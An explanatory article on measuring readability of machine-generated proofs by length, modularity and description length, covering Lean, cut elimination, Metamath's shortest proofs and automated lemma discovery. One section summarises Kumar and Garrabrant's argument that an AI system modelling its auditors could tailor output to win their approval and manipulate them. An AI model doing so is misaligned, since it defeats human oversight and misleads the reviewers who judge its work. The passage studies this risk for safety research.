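# Structural proxies for readable machine output: brevity, modularity and description length

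## What is a structural proxy for readability, and why leave the reader out?

A structural proxy for readability is a number that a computer calculates from a text alone and that people use in place of a test on readers. Examples are the length of a proof, the number of times a program reuses its own parts, and the number of bits needed to write down a formula. These measures matter most for text that machines produce in bulk, such as proofs from automated provers, programs from code generators, and equations that a search program fits to data. In these fields, a machine can check whether the output is correct, or how closely it fits, far more easily than anyone can check whether people can follow it.

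### One theorem, proved twice

If b is even, then a × b is even for any whole number a. The proof on paper is short. Since b is even, b = k + k for some whole number k. Then a × b = a × k + a × k, which is a number added to itself, so it is even.

Here is that argument in Lean, a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language step by step:

```lean
theorem short (a b : ℕ) : Even b → Even (a * b) :=
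  fun ⟨k, hk⟩ ↦ ⟨a * k, by rw [hk, mul_add]⟩
```

And here it is again, with the steps named:

```lean
theorem named (a b : ℕ) : Even b → Even (a * b) :=
  fun ⟨k, (half : b = k + k)⟩ ↦
    have product : a * b = a * k + a * k := by rw [half, mul_add]
    show ∃ l, a * b = l + l from ⟨a * k, product⟩
```

Both proofs follow examples in *Mathematics in Lean*, the textbook by Jeremy Avigad and Patrick Massot, with the names changed. In each, the left-hand brackets unpack the evenness of b into a number k and the fact that b = k + k. The proof then has to supply a number that gives a × b when added to itself. It supplies a × k, and the command `rw` does the rewriting that justifies this choice. The longer proof is declarative, meaning that it states each intermediate claim so that a person can follow it without running Lean.

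Lean ultimately checks a proof term, an expression that spells out the whole derivation. People rarely write large terms by hand. They write a tactic script, a list of commands such as `rw`, and Lean builds the term from it. In the example, `mul_add` is a lemma, an already proved result that later proofs can cite. It states the distributive law and is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human reviewers maintain.

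The textbook also gives a proof that calls Lean's simplifier with a set of rules about odd and even numbers: `by intros; simp [*, parity_simps]`. If each word, symbol and bracket counts as one token and the theorem's statement is left out, this automated proof has 9 tokens, the one-liner 20 and the declarative proof 56. Judged by length, the automated proof is easily the most readable, but it doesn't show why the theorem holds.

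*Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook, acknowledges that proofs made of tactics can be shorter and easier to write but harder to read, because the reader has to predict what each command will do. Lean's editor partly makes up for this by displaying what remains to be proved at every line, but someone reading a printout doesn't have that help.

But length can also hurt readability. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a Lean proof that the automated prover Seed-Prover wrote for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version. Gu and colleagues argue that such length makes proofs hard to understand and limits their value as a source of insight. The two positions are compatible, because cutting a redundant step and cutting a signpost both shorten a proof,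 but only the first is likely to help the reader.

Lean's reference manual explains that the system has a property called proof irrelevance, under which there is no technical reason to prefer one proof term to another proof of the same statement. A preference for readable proofs therefore has to come from something other than the proof checker.

### Brevity, modularity and description length

Brevity is the simplest family of measures. Gu and colleagues write the task as a minimisation: given a statement s, find

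p* = argmin over all x that prove s of 𝓛(x),

where 𝓛 is any measure of complexity that a program can compute from the proof and that always returns the same value. Their own 𝓛 is the number of tokens that a Lean-specific tokenizer produces. Long names cost no more than short ones, and line breaks and comments cost nothing. That last choice has a consequence. *Mathematics in Lean* also prints a tactic script for the theorem above with an English comment over each command. Strip the comments out and the score does not move, though a beginner would surely miss them.

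A length measure must also specify whether it applies to the script or the term, because the two can differ greatly in size. Lean's textbook gives two proofs of "p and q and p", one with five commands and one with two, and Lean builds the identical term from both. Short scripts can also produce terms of very different sizes. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that, for a fact like 2 + 2 = 4, the tactic `simp` builds long explicit chains of rewriting, while the tactic `decide` builds a term with two nodes and leaves the work to the checker. So the nine-token proof above may well produce the longest term of the group.

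Modularity concerns how a text divides into parts and how much those parts are used. Typical measures are how often proofs cite a lemma, how many intermediate claims a proof introduces, and how deeply claims are nested. Logicians call proving an intermediate claim and then using it a cut. In a cut-free proof, the proof of each such claim appears wherever the claim would have been used. The two Lean proofs above are an example, since replacing `product` with its proof and dropping the labels leaves the one-liner.

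Description length counts the symbols or bits it takes to write something down in a given language. Its best-known use is the rule of minimum description length (MDL), which picks, from a set of hypotheses, the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D given H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. The sum penalises a hypothesis that is too crude, because the data then take many bits to encode, and one that is too elaborate, because it takes many bits to state.

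For example, suppose the data are 64 binary digits that alternate (010101...) except for two wrong digits. Suppose the agreed language uses 2 bits to state the hypothesis "no pattern" and 10 bits to state "the digits alternate, starting with 0". Listing the exceptions takes 7 bits for how many there are and 6 bits for the position of each, since 64 = 2⁶.

| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total |
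|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| The digits alternate | 10 | 7 + 2 × 6 = 19 | 29 |
| The string is exactly this one, written out | 66 | 0 | 66 |

Alternation gives a much shorter total description, even with the errors included. It remains shorter with up to eight wrong digits, when the total reaches 65 bits, and becomes longer at nine. The 10 bits are a stipulation, and a language in which alternation is awkward to express would give a different figure.

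The same calculation applies to libraries. Let H be a stock of lemmas and D the proofs that use them. A lemma that takes 40 tokens to state and prove, and that shortens each proof citing it from 15 tokens to 5, saves 10 tokens per use. It breaks even at the fourth use and reduces the total length from the fifth. By this measure, `mul_add` is worth including because proofs can cite it wherever they multiply out a bracket, but the step `product` adds length because it occurs only once. Naming a step can still make an argument easier to follow, even if the name is never used again. Reuse can lower both description length and a plain token count, but neither measures this benefit to the reader.

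### Why leave the reader out?

Researchers leave the reader out because human reading is too slow. A token count takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, and Lean can check after each rewrite that the new text still proves the old theorem. Gu and colleagues used both checks in training. In one of their schemes, the model generated four rewrites of each of about 145,000 proofs. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the shortest valid rewrite of each proof became a training example for the next round if it was at least a fifth shorter than the original. Nobody had to write example simplifications. Reading all of the roughly 580,000 rewrites from one round at five minutes each would take a person about 48,000 hours, or some 24 working years.

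The other reason comes from AI safety. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give it in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay on designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level or greater ability. They define a "human model" as anything in a system that predicts what people want, approve of or do. Most safety research relies on such models because human values are hard to write down and a system can try to learn them instead. Kumar and Garrabrant call for more work on systems without human models.

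Kumar and Garrabrant's central argument is that a human audit of an AI system's output is weaker evidence when the system has a model of the auditors. Suppose an AGI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system only knows about transport, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If the system also has a detailed model of what inspectors approve of, their approval is weaker evidence, because the system may have fitted the design to their approval in ways that make the network worse. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The more the output depends on facts about the judges, the less independent the judges' verdict is. They compare this to a student who revises from past papers, whose marks become a worse measure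 of their knowledge of the subject as they rise. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its link to a goal once someone optimises it.

Another worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can better predict which mistakes they will overlook and how they will react to being misled, so Kumar and Garrabrant place human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". A bug in such a system could therefore do worse damage than the same bug in a system without the model.

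Theorem proving is one example of a task that does not depend on people. Under a related proposal, STEM AI, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools to inspect its internal workings and confirm that it reasons about nothing else. The hope is that a system without a model of human behaviour would be much less able to deceive anyone. Even in theory, the training restriction is not a full guarantee, because a system that reasons only about its permitted subjects might still build another system that reasons about other things.

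Kumar and Garrabrant write about AGI designs, but their argument carries over fairly directly to readable proofs. A system trained on readers' answers to the question "was this clear?" will learn whatever makes readers answer yes. Suppose a second system is trained instead on token counts and whether Lean accepts the proof. If a reader finds one of its proofs clear, that is better evidence of clarity, because the reward did not select for that reaction. Lean rules out false proofs in both cases, but the reader's sense of having understood, and her view of what the theorem means, can still be manipulated. Length can also be gamed by what Lean users call golfing, which is rewriting a proof until its text is as short as possible. But a golfed proof is visibly cryptic, whereas a text tuned to feel clear can fail without anyone noticing.

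The main objection is that this kind of ignorance makes a system hard to oversee. People can judge results without revealing much about themselves, and Lean can do it for them. But no one has a neat, impersonal rule for good reasoning, so feedback on how a system reasons has to reveal a great deal about the people who give it. Without that feedback, the system has to find its own way of reasoning, which may be one that nobody would have approved. Researchers who are optimistic about oversight therefore think human feedback on reasoning makes systems safer on balance.

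Kumar and Garrabrant raise two problems with leaving out human models. It is unclear how to put a system to good use if it has no grasp of what people want, and even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Both problems apply to structural proxies in particular. Readability is a relation between a text and a person, so a measure that leaves out the person needs some other justification, which in practice is a human guess that shorter or more modular text is clearer. A system may also have learned about people before it was trained on the measure. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that a system trained on human text is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial environment. ProofOptimizer started as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, so it had already been trained on text from millions of people, even though its reward doesn't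 involve a reader.

The safety case for structural proxies is therefore narrower than the case for STEM AI. With today's language models, a proxy takes readers out of the reward, but the model still contains information about them. The proxy still removes the direct pressure to please readers, which Kumar and Garrabrant consider the worse part of the problem. They accept that some pressure returns whenever developers look at the output, dislike it and adjust the system, but they expect it to be weaker because it acts less often. These qualifications don't apply to the argument from cost.

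### What readers can show

A proxy for understanding stands in for some measure of what a person gets from a text. Researchers have several such measures, which measure different things. The easiest is self-report, in which researchers ask a reader whether she followed a proof, but she can sincerely believe she did and be wrong.

A comprehension test consists of questions with right answers. For the theorem above, one might ask where the proof uses the fact that b is even, or whether the argument would still work if b were divisible by three instead. It would, with b = k + k + k. A reader who can answer the second question understands something that a reader who only checked each line may have missed. Reading time measures effort, but a short time can mean either that the text was easy or that the reader gave up, so it is most informative alongside a test score.

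In expert ratings, mathematicians or programmers score how simple, beautiful or explanatory a text is. These scores are appraisals of the text, whereas comprehension is what a reader can demonstrate. A text can be rated highly and still be hard for some readers to understand. An expert may rate the nine-token parity proof highly because she supplies the missing argument herself without noticing, but a student who has only the nine tokens cannot do that.

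Kumar and Garrabrant similarly distinguish what people actually want from the procedures for finding it out, such as asking for approval or seeing what looks good in limited time. Self-reports and ratings are close to measures of what looks good. Tests come closer to measuring what people actually want, though a text could in principle prepare readers for the test questions without teaching them anything else.

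## How much shorter do lemmas make a proof, and what does a shortest proof look like?

A lemma shortens a proof if the proof uses it often enough, and for some theorems a proof without lemmas would be too long for anyone to write down. Logicians study this by comparing proofs with and without cuts.

### The cut rule

The German logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced the cut rule in the 1930s. It belongs to a system in which every line has the form Γ ⊢ A, meaning that the conclusion A follows from the list of assumptions Γ. The rule is:

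from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

Here A is the lemma. One part of the proof establishes A and another assumes it to reach C, so A doesn't appear in the result. In Lean, a `have` step is a cut.

Gentzen proved that every theorem with a proof that uses cuts also has a proof without them, and he gave a procedure for converting one into the other. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) sets out the argument. The procedure moves each cut on a lemma A up through the proof to the steps that built A from smaller formulas, then replaces it with cuts on those formulas. If A is "B implies D", for instance, the procedure replaces the cut on A with one cut on B and one on D. Repeating this makes the lemmas smaller until none is left. Every formula in the final proof is then part of the theorem's statement, except that particular terms may replace its variables.

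Automated provers typically produce proofs without cuts because a search limited to parts of the statement has far fewer possibilities to cover (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014, *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*).

Eliminating a cut puts a copy of the lemma's proof at each place that uses the lemma, or deletes that proof if there is no such place. Aryal measures size by drawing a proof term as a tree and counting the nodes. A lemma with a proof of p nodes and u uses then saves space when

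(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A lemma used once never shortens a proof, and a lemma used twice shortens it if the lemma's own proof has more than three nodes. In Mathlib, 74% of cuts are used exactly once, so most cuts organise a proof without shortening it.

### The doubling example

Hetzl and colleagues give a simple case in which lemmas make a proof much shorter. Let P be a property of whole numbers. Assume P(0) and that, for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). The task is to prove P(2ⁿ).

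The direct proof applies the rule 2ⁿ times, going from P(0) to P(1), then to P(2), and so on up to P(2ⁿ). For n = 10, that is 1,024 times.

No cut-free proof can do better. Suppose a cut-free proof of P(1,024) never used the step from 500 to 501. If P(x) means "x is at most 500", then P(0) and every instance of the rule except that step are true, but P(1,024) is false. The steps in the supposed proof therefore can't establish its conclusion.

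The shorter proof uses a series of lemmas, each proved by using the previous one twice. Let Lₖ be the statement that, for every x, if P(x) then P(x + 2ᵏ). L₀ is the original rule, since 2⁰ = 1. To prove Lₖ₊₁, assume P(x). Applying Lₖ gives P(x + 2ᵏ), and applying it again to x + 2ᵏ gives P(x + 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ), which is P(x + 2ᵏ⁺¹).

For n = 10, the proof establishes L₁ to L₉ in this way. It then applies L₉ to 0, which gives P(512), and to 512, which gives P(1,024). The proof uses the original rule and each of the nine lemmas twice, for 20 uses in all.

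| n | Conclusion | Uses of the rule, without lemmas | Uses of the rule and lemmas together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | P(8) | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | P(1,024) | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | P(1,048,576) | 1,048,576 | 40 |

Eliminating the cuts undoes the saving, because each of the two uses of L₉ then needs its own copy of the proof of L₉. This leads to four uses of L₈, eight of L₇, and eventually 1,024 uses of the rule. Hetzl and colleagues compare the proof with cuts to a number written in binary, and the proof without cuts to the same number written as a row of strokes.

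The saving depends on the variable x in each lemma. No two steps in the direct proof are the same, because one goes from 0 to 1, another from 1 to 2, and so on. A program that only stored each repeated passage once would therefore save nothing. But the steps all follow the same pattern, and Lₖ states that pattern for all x at once.

The table counts steps, and counting symbols would give different results. Hetzl and colleagues write 1,024 as a function symbol applied 1,024 times, so even their statement of the theorem is long. A language with a symbol for powers of two keeps the statement short, but the proof must then also justify that 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹.

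### Towers of exponentials

The doubling example gives an exponential saving, but Richard Statman in 1979 and V. P. Orevkov in 1982 proved that the saving can be much larger. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality*, state that there are theorems with proofs of length n that use cuts, but whose shortest cut-free proofs have length 2ₙ. Here 2₀ = 1, and each later term is 2 raised to the power of the term before. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term has 19,729 digits. Because the height of this tower of powers increases with n, the cut-free proofs eventually become longer than any tower of fixed height, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

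The idea behind the proof is to apply the doubling trick to itself. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, gives a version of it. Let I be a property with I(0) and the rule that I(x) implies I(x + 1), and define a series of further properties:

- ψ₀(x) means I(x).
- ψᵢ₊₁(x) means that, for every y, if ψᵢ(y) then ψᵢ(y + 2ˣ).

ψ₁(x) means that adding 2ˣ to any number with property I gives another number with property I. The doubling example proved ψ₁(0), ψ₁(1), ψ₁(2) and so on, one at a time. But the same reasoning proves that ψ₁(x) implies ψ₁(x + 1) for every x, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. So ψ₁, like I, holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. We can therefore repeat the construction with ψ₁ in place of I, then with ψ₂, and so on.

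Setting y = 0 in the definition shows that ψᵢ₊₁(x) implies ψᵢ(2ˣ), so each step down the series replaces x with 2ˣ. Starting from ψ₅(0), the proof reaches ψ₄(1), ψ₃(2), ψ₂(4), ψ₁(16) and finally I(65,536). If it starts one level higher, it reaches I of the number with 19,729 digits. The longest chain of steps grows only in proportion to the number of levels. A cut-free proof still has to use every instance of the rule, for the same reason as before, and Buss shows that this remains true even if the proof may use lemmas that don't contain "for all" or "there exists".

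The step count leaves out how complicated the lemmas become. Written in full, ψ₃ mentions I eight times inside three layers of "for every", and each further level doubles the number of mentions. Logicians know shorter formulas with the same meaning, but these are hardly easier to understand. Buss measures how deeply the logical symbols are nested in a proof's most complicated lemma, and he proves that the height of the tower can come within a constant of that depth. The largest reductions in length come from lemmas with deeply nested statements. A reader of the short proof has far fewer steps to follow, but has to understand each lemma.

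Large savings also occur without quantifiers. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, an introduction to the complexity of cut elimination, reports that this principle has polynomial-size proofs with cuts but needs exponential-size proofs without them.

### What Boolos concluded

In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists" over individual objects such as numbers. Its derivation takes a few pages in a textbook system that permits lemmas, but in one without cuts, nobody could write it down in the physical universe. Aryal takes Boolos's point to be that lemmas are dispensable only in principle.

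Boolos compared natural deduction, which permits lemmas, with the method of trees, which doesn't. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes his conclusion that the most significant feature of natural deduction is that it lets people prove subsidiary conclusions and then use them. Boolos thought this mattered more than natural deduction's closer resemblance to ordinary reasoning, and he held that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in a system without this feature.

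In a later paper, *A Curious Inference*, Boolos showed that lemmas are sometimes not enough. The example has the same form as the doubling example: a property D holds of 1, it passes from each number to the next, and the task is to prove that it holds of one particular huge number. The number is f(5, 5), where f satisfies

f(n, 1) = 2,

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2,

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

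These equations make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) a tower of x twos. The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Boolos showed that a first-order derivation would be impossibly long even in a system that permits lemmas. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties of numbers, a person can easily write the derivation down. It defines the numbers reachable from 1 by repeatedly adding 1, then proves that applying f to such numbers always gives another one. Jeff Ketland has checked a version of it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Heck reports that Boolos used the example to argue that a proper formalisation of ordinary mathematical reasoning must be second-order.

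These examples are artificial. Heck's message replies to the logician Harvey Friedman, who gives the similar example that a property which passes from each number to the next reaches a tower of eight twos. Friedman estimates that the proof with lemmas would take about ten pages of ordinary mathematics, while a cut-free proof would not fit into the solar system. He considers it an open problem to find a familiar, important theorem with a gap this large. The results therefore show how much lemmas can shorten a proof, but not how much they shorten a typical one.

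### Hilbert's question and the search for short proofs

David Hilbert presented his list of open mathematical problems in 1900, and the published version has 23. He considered adding a 24th, which asked for criteria for judging how simple a proof is and a way to show that a given proof is the simplest possible. It stayed in his notebook until the historian Rüdiger Thiele published it about a century later. Thiele and Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, linked the question to computer searches for short proofs. Counting steps is only one way to make "simplest" precise, but it lets us compare two proofs without relying on taste.

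Much of this search has taken place in propositional logic, which deals with "not", "implies" and similar connectives. Its usual rule of inference is detachment, or modus ponens, which infers q from "p implies q" and p. The Irish logician Carew Meredith devised a compact version called condensed detachment. *CD Tools* (Wernhard, 2022) describes it as detachment combined with unification, a procedure that finds the most general substitution for the variables that makes the two formulas fit. Because the rule determines the substitutions, one only needs to record which formulas it combines. Dxy stands for the rule applied to x, a proof of the implication, and y, a proof of its condition.

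In 1936 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz found the shortest single axiom from which every truth about implication follows. *Learning from Łukasiewicz and Meredith* (2021) reports that his derivation of the usual three axioms from it, published in 1948, has 34 detachments, and that Meredith followed with a "very slight abridgement" of 33. In *Investigations into Proof Structures*, Wernhard and Bibel (2023) say that Wernhard's program then found a proof much shorter than any that a person or machine had found before.

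Lemmas also helped Wernhard's prover find proofs. When the prover worked only backwards from the goal, two configurations together solved 89 of 196 condensed detachment problems. When it also worked forwards from the axioms and stored the lemmas it found, four configurations together solved 176.

Wos used lemmas in a similar way with the prover OTTER. In *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning*, he describes a search that used lemmas proved in one run as starting points for the next and reached Łukasiewicz's three-axiom system in three runs. He insisted on a proof that used only condensed detachment because he conjectured that such proofs generally give more insight and are often easier to follow, but he did not test this on readers.

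### A shortest known proof

Metamath, a system for computer-checked proofs, keeps a public collection of the shortest known condensed detachment proofs of about 200 theorems, most of them from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A variant of the collection, *luk pmproofs*, starts from three axioms by Łukasiewicz:

1. (ψ → φ) → ((φ → χ) → (ψ → χ))
2. (¬ψ → ψ) → ψ
3. ψ → (¬ψ → φ)

Its proof that every statement implies itself is the string `DD132`. This means: apply axiom 1 to axiom 3, then apply the result to axiom 2. Written out, the proof is:

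| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬ψ → ψ) → ψ | axiom 2 |
| 2 | ψ → (¬ψ → ψ) | axiom 3 |
| 3 | (ψ → (¬ψ → ψ)) → (((¬ψ → ψ) → ψ) → (ψ → ψ)) | axiom 1 |
| 4 | ((¬ψ → ψ) → ψ) → (ψ → ψ) | detachment, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ψ → ψ | detachment, lines 1 and 4 |

The idea is that ψ implies "not-ψ implies ψ", which in turn implies ψ. But the string contains no formulas, so a reader has to work out all five lines to see this. The proof also takes a detour through negation, which doesn't appear in the theorem. The detour happens to fit the axioms, but the proof gives no reason for choosing it.

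This is manageable with five symbols, but the longest proof in the main Metamath collection has 1,579. It shows that "if and only if" is associative, meaning that it doesn't matter where the brackets go. The proof consists of 789 Ds and 790 references to axioms, with no intermediate statements and no named parts. Writing out the formulas doesn't help, because most of the proofs in *luk pmproofs* become very large in that form.

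Metamath's main library, by contrast, proves theorems from lemmas. Its proof of Peirce's law, ((φ → ψ) → φ) → φ, has three lines. The first two are that φ is true if φ → ψ is false, and that φ implies φ. The third combines them to cover both cases, since the assumption gives φ if φ → ψ is true. Someone who knows the lemmas can see at once that this is an argument by cases. In *Terry Tao's QED game*, Norman Megill (2018), who created Metamath, expanded this proof to the axioms for fun. He warned that the command for doing this is normally dangerous, since it could produce quadrillions of steps for all but the earliest theorems in the library.

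### Which minimum, and who can find it?

The length of the shortest proof depends on the axioms. The formula (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)) is an axiom in Metamath, so its proof there has one step. Samiro Discher reports in *Principia Mathematica theorems derived from Łukasiewicz axioms* (2025) that the shortest derivation he could find from Łukasiewicz's axioms has 91 steps. Wolfram Science compares the shortest proofs that an automated prover found for 582 logical equivalences in each of eight axiom systems. The longest had 42 steps in one system and 179 in another.

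How much lemmas shorten a proof also depends on how one measures length. Wernhard's program calculates three measures for a condensed detachment proof. Tree size counts every detachment, with each subproof written out in full wherever it is used. Compacted size counts the detachments when each distinct subproof is included only once. Height is the length of the longest chain of detachments. For example, with p → (q → p) as the only axiom, labeled 1, the proof `DD11D11` uses the subproof `D11` twice, so its tree size is 3, its compacted size is 2 and its height is 2. The proof is seven symbols long as written.

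That example is also a poor proof, because its conclusion is the axiom itself, which has a proof of one symbol. Wernhard's program can partly simplify such proofs by finding subproofs whose conclusion makes no difference to the result and replacing each with a simple one. Shortening of this kind probably helps any reader.

The choice between tree size and compacted size matters more. The Metamath collection counts the whole string, so it counts a long subproof ten times if the proof uses it ten times. Searching for the smallest total therefore doesn't favour results that are useful in several places. Compacted size does favour them because it counts a repeated subproof only once, which is closer to how a mathematician uses a lemma. However, this saving applies only to subproofs that recur exactly.

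Whatever the measure, the shortest proof is hard to find. Ordinary provers don't search for it. OTTER, for example, normally discards a result when it finds a more general one, even if the more general one has a longer derivation. The sure method is to generate every proof up to a given length, and *pmGenerator*, a program from the same project as *luk pmproofs*, does this for condensed detachment as far as computing power allows. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so to confirm that one 65-step proof is minimal, the program would have to generate an estimated 12.75 terabytes of shorter proofs.

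For longer theorems, people shorten the best proof they have. Discher (2022), in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*, cut the associativity proof from 2,127 steps to 1,883. In *Massive improvements found for pmproofs.txt and 1-base challenge* (2025), he shortened 38 proofs by 1,430 steps in total and cut the associativity proof from 1,851 steps to its current 1,579. The 2,127-step proof was therefore at least a third longer than necessary, and nobody has shown that the current one is minimal.

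Once someone has a proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest one by checking every shorter candidate. But Hetzl and colleagues point out that no general method can calculate, from a first-order statement alone, how long a proof of it might need to be. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying all proofs up to that length, which is known to be impossible. Propositional logic does have a decision procedure, since a truth table settles every case, but nobody knows whether some proof system gives every true formula a proof of polynomial length. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* notes that such a system exists if and only if NP = co-NP, and whether that holds is a major open problem in computer science.

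## Can a program find the lemmas that a proof lacks?

A program can find some missing lemmas, mainly those of a simple form. Gentzen's procedure removes lemmas from a proof mechanically. Hetzl and colleagues developed a method for the reverse task, called cut introduction, which turns a cut-free proof (one without lemmas) into a shorter proof of the same theorem that uses lemmas. The method works only from the instances of the assumptions that the original proof uses. Reversing Gentzen's procedure step by step isn't feasible, because some steps delete part of a proof and the program would have to guess what was there.

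### From nine instances to one lemma

The doubling example assumes P(0) and the rule that P(x) implies P(x + 1). If the goal is changed to P(9), a cut-free proof uses the rule nine times, once for each x from 0 to 8.

The program starts by listing these nine numbers. It then looks for a small grammar, a set of replacement rules, that generates exactly this list. One such grammar is:

start → x, or x + 1, or x + 2

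x → 0, or 3, or 6

Choosing one option from each line gives every number from 0 to 8 once. The grammar has six options in place of nine numbers.

The program compares subsets of the list and works out the largest pattern that the members of each subset share. The numbers 1, 4 and 7 share the pattern x + 1, where x is 0, 3 or 6. The numbers 2, 5 and 8 share x + 2 with the same values of x, so the program stores the two patterns together. It then adds the pattern x for 0, 3 and 6, so the three patterns cover the whole list.

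The next step is to read a lemma off the grammar. The first line gives the instances of the rule that prove the lemma, and the second gives the places where the main proof uses it. The grammar doesn't determine the lemma's statement, but the conjunction of all the instances in the first line always works. Here the lemma is that, for every x, P(x) implies P(x + 1), P(x + 1) implies P(x + 2), and P(x + 2) implies P(x + 3).

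This lemma is correct but clumsy, so the program simplifies it. It merges two implications that share a middle term and discards the originals. After each merger, it checks that the lemma still proves the theorem when applied at 0, 3 and 6. If the check fails, the program abandons that line of search, because anything that follows from a lemma that is too weak is also too weak. Two mergers leave the lemma that P(x) implies P(x + 3). Applying it at 0, 3 and 6 gives P(3), P(6) and P(9). The new proof uses the original rule three times and the lemma three times, so it needs six instances instead of nine.

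Hetzl and colleagues' software found 693 grammars for this proof. Another grammar of size six swaps the roles of the numbers, using the patterns x, x + 3 and x + 6 with the values 0, 1 and 2. Its lemma says that P(x) implies P(x + 1), P(x + 3) implies P(x + 4), and P(x + 6) implies P(x + 7). These implications share no middle terms, so the program cannot merge them, and the main proof still needs all nine steps. The instance count is six for both grammars. To choose among such grammars, the software builds a proof from each of the smallest ones and keeps the proof with the fewest inferences.

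### One lemma or many

A lemma with a patterns and b places of use can replace at most a × b instances with a + b. Replacing n instances therefore leaves at least 2√n, so one lemma can reduce the 1,024 instances in the doubling example to 64 at best.

To find more lemmas, the program runs the same search on the list of patterns. For P(8), it finds the two lemmas that P(x) implies P(x + 2) and that P(x) implies P(x + 4). For P(1,024), it finds nine lemmas and reduces the instances to 20, the same number as in the previous section's proof with lemmas. Hetzl and colleagues prove that the method exponentially reduces both the number of instances and the number of inferences for the whole family of doubling examples.

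They also prove that, in one sense, the method reverses Gentzen's procedure. If the procedure eliminates lemmas of this kind from a proof and deletes nothing along the way, a search through all possible grammars will find the original proof's grammar. This recovers where the lost lemmas were used, but not necessarily what they were, because different lemmas can fit the same grammar.

### Results on prover output

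The original method handled equations poorly and produced only lemmas with one variable. Hetzl and colleagues extended it in both respects. In one example, P(x, y) describes two piles, and a rule moves one unit at a time from the first pile to the second. Another assumption is that f(x) is two more than x. The task is to move eight units, written as f applied four times. A cut-free proof uses 12 instances, eight for the moves and four for the equation. The program finds a lemma with two variables that moves four units at once and includes the equations it needs. Proving the lemma takes eight instances and the main proof uses it twice, for a total of 10.

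They tested the extended method on proofs by Prover9, an automated prover, from a public collection of prover output. Of 6,341 proofs, they could convert 5,254 into the required form. In 2,405 of these, no assumption was used more than once, so the method had nothing to compress. That left 2,849 proofs.

| Result | Share of the 2,849 proofs |
|---|---|
| The program found a lemma | 19% |
| The program showed that no single lemma would help | 49% |
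| No result, often because of the 60-second time limit | about 32% |

The program counted a lemma as a success if the new proof had no more instances than the old one, so the 19% may include some proofs whose number of instances stayed the same. Hetzl and colleagues plot the individual reductions and call them significant, but they don't give an average.

Many of the proofs were too short to benefit. The smallest case in which one lemma saves anything has two patterns and three places of use, where the lemma reduces six instances to five. 46% of the proofs had ten instances or fewer. The program ran out of time on most proofs with more than about 50 instances. The 49% also refers only to lemmas that fit the instances in the given proof, and a different proof of the same theorem might have a useful lemma.

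Extending the program to several variables clearly helped, since 22% of the 548 proofs it could compress were incompressible for the version limited to one variable.

### Lemmas that say something exists

All the lemmas so far have the form "for all x, something holds". Many lemmas in mathematics also involve existence, such as "for every number there is a larger prime". Leitsch and Lettmann (2016), in *The problem of Π₂-cut-introduction*, extended the method to a single lemma of the form "for every x there is a y". They note that lemmas with only "for all" can shorten a proof by at most an exponential amount, so they cannot produce the towers in the previous section.

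Their main example shows what such a lemma can do. Suppose every point x links to at least one of f₁(x), f₂(x), ..., fₙ(x), but we don't know which. If x links to y, then x also links to f(y). If a chain of n − 1 links goes from a point x through points of the form f(y), then x links to a point of the form g(v). The task is to prove that some point links to a point of the form g(v).

A cut-free proof has to follow n possibilities at every link of the chain, and it needs more than nⁿ instances. A proof that uses the lemma that every x has a link to f(y) for some y doesn't have to track which possibility occurred, and it needs 4n + 3 instances. For n = 10, this is 43 instead of more than 10 billion. The lemma probably also helps a reader, because it states the only fact about the n possibilities that matters to the argument.

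These lemmas are much harder to find automatically. Every grammar in the simpler method yields a lemma, but Leitsch and Lettmann give a grammar for the harder form that yields none. It is an open problem whether a program can always decide if a suitable lemma exists. Leitsch and Lettmann had to work out the grammars by hand, and they report tests on only six small cases, the largest of which took about 25 seconds. Their program could produce a lemma once someone had found the right grammar, but finding it is a large part of the work.

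### Reusing parts of proofs

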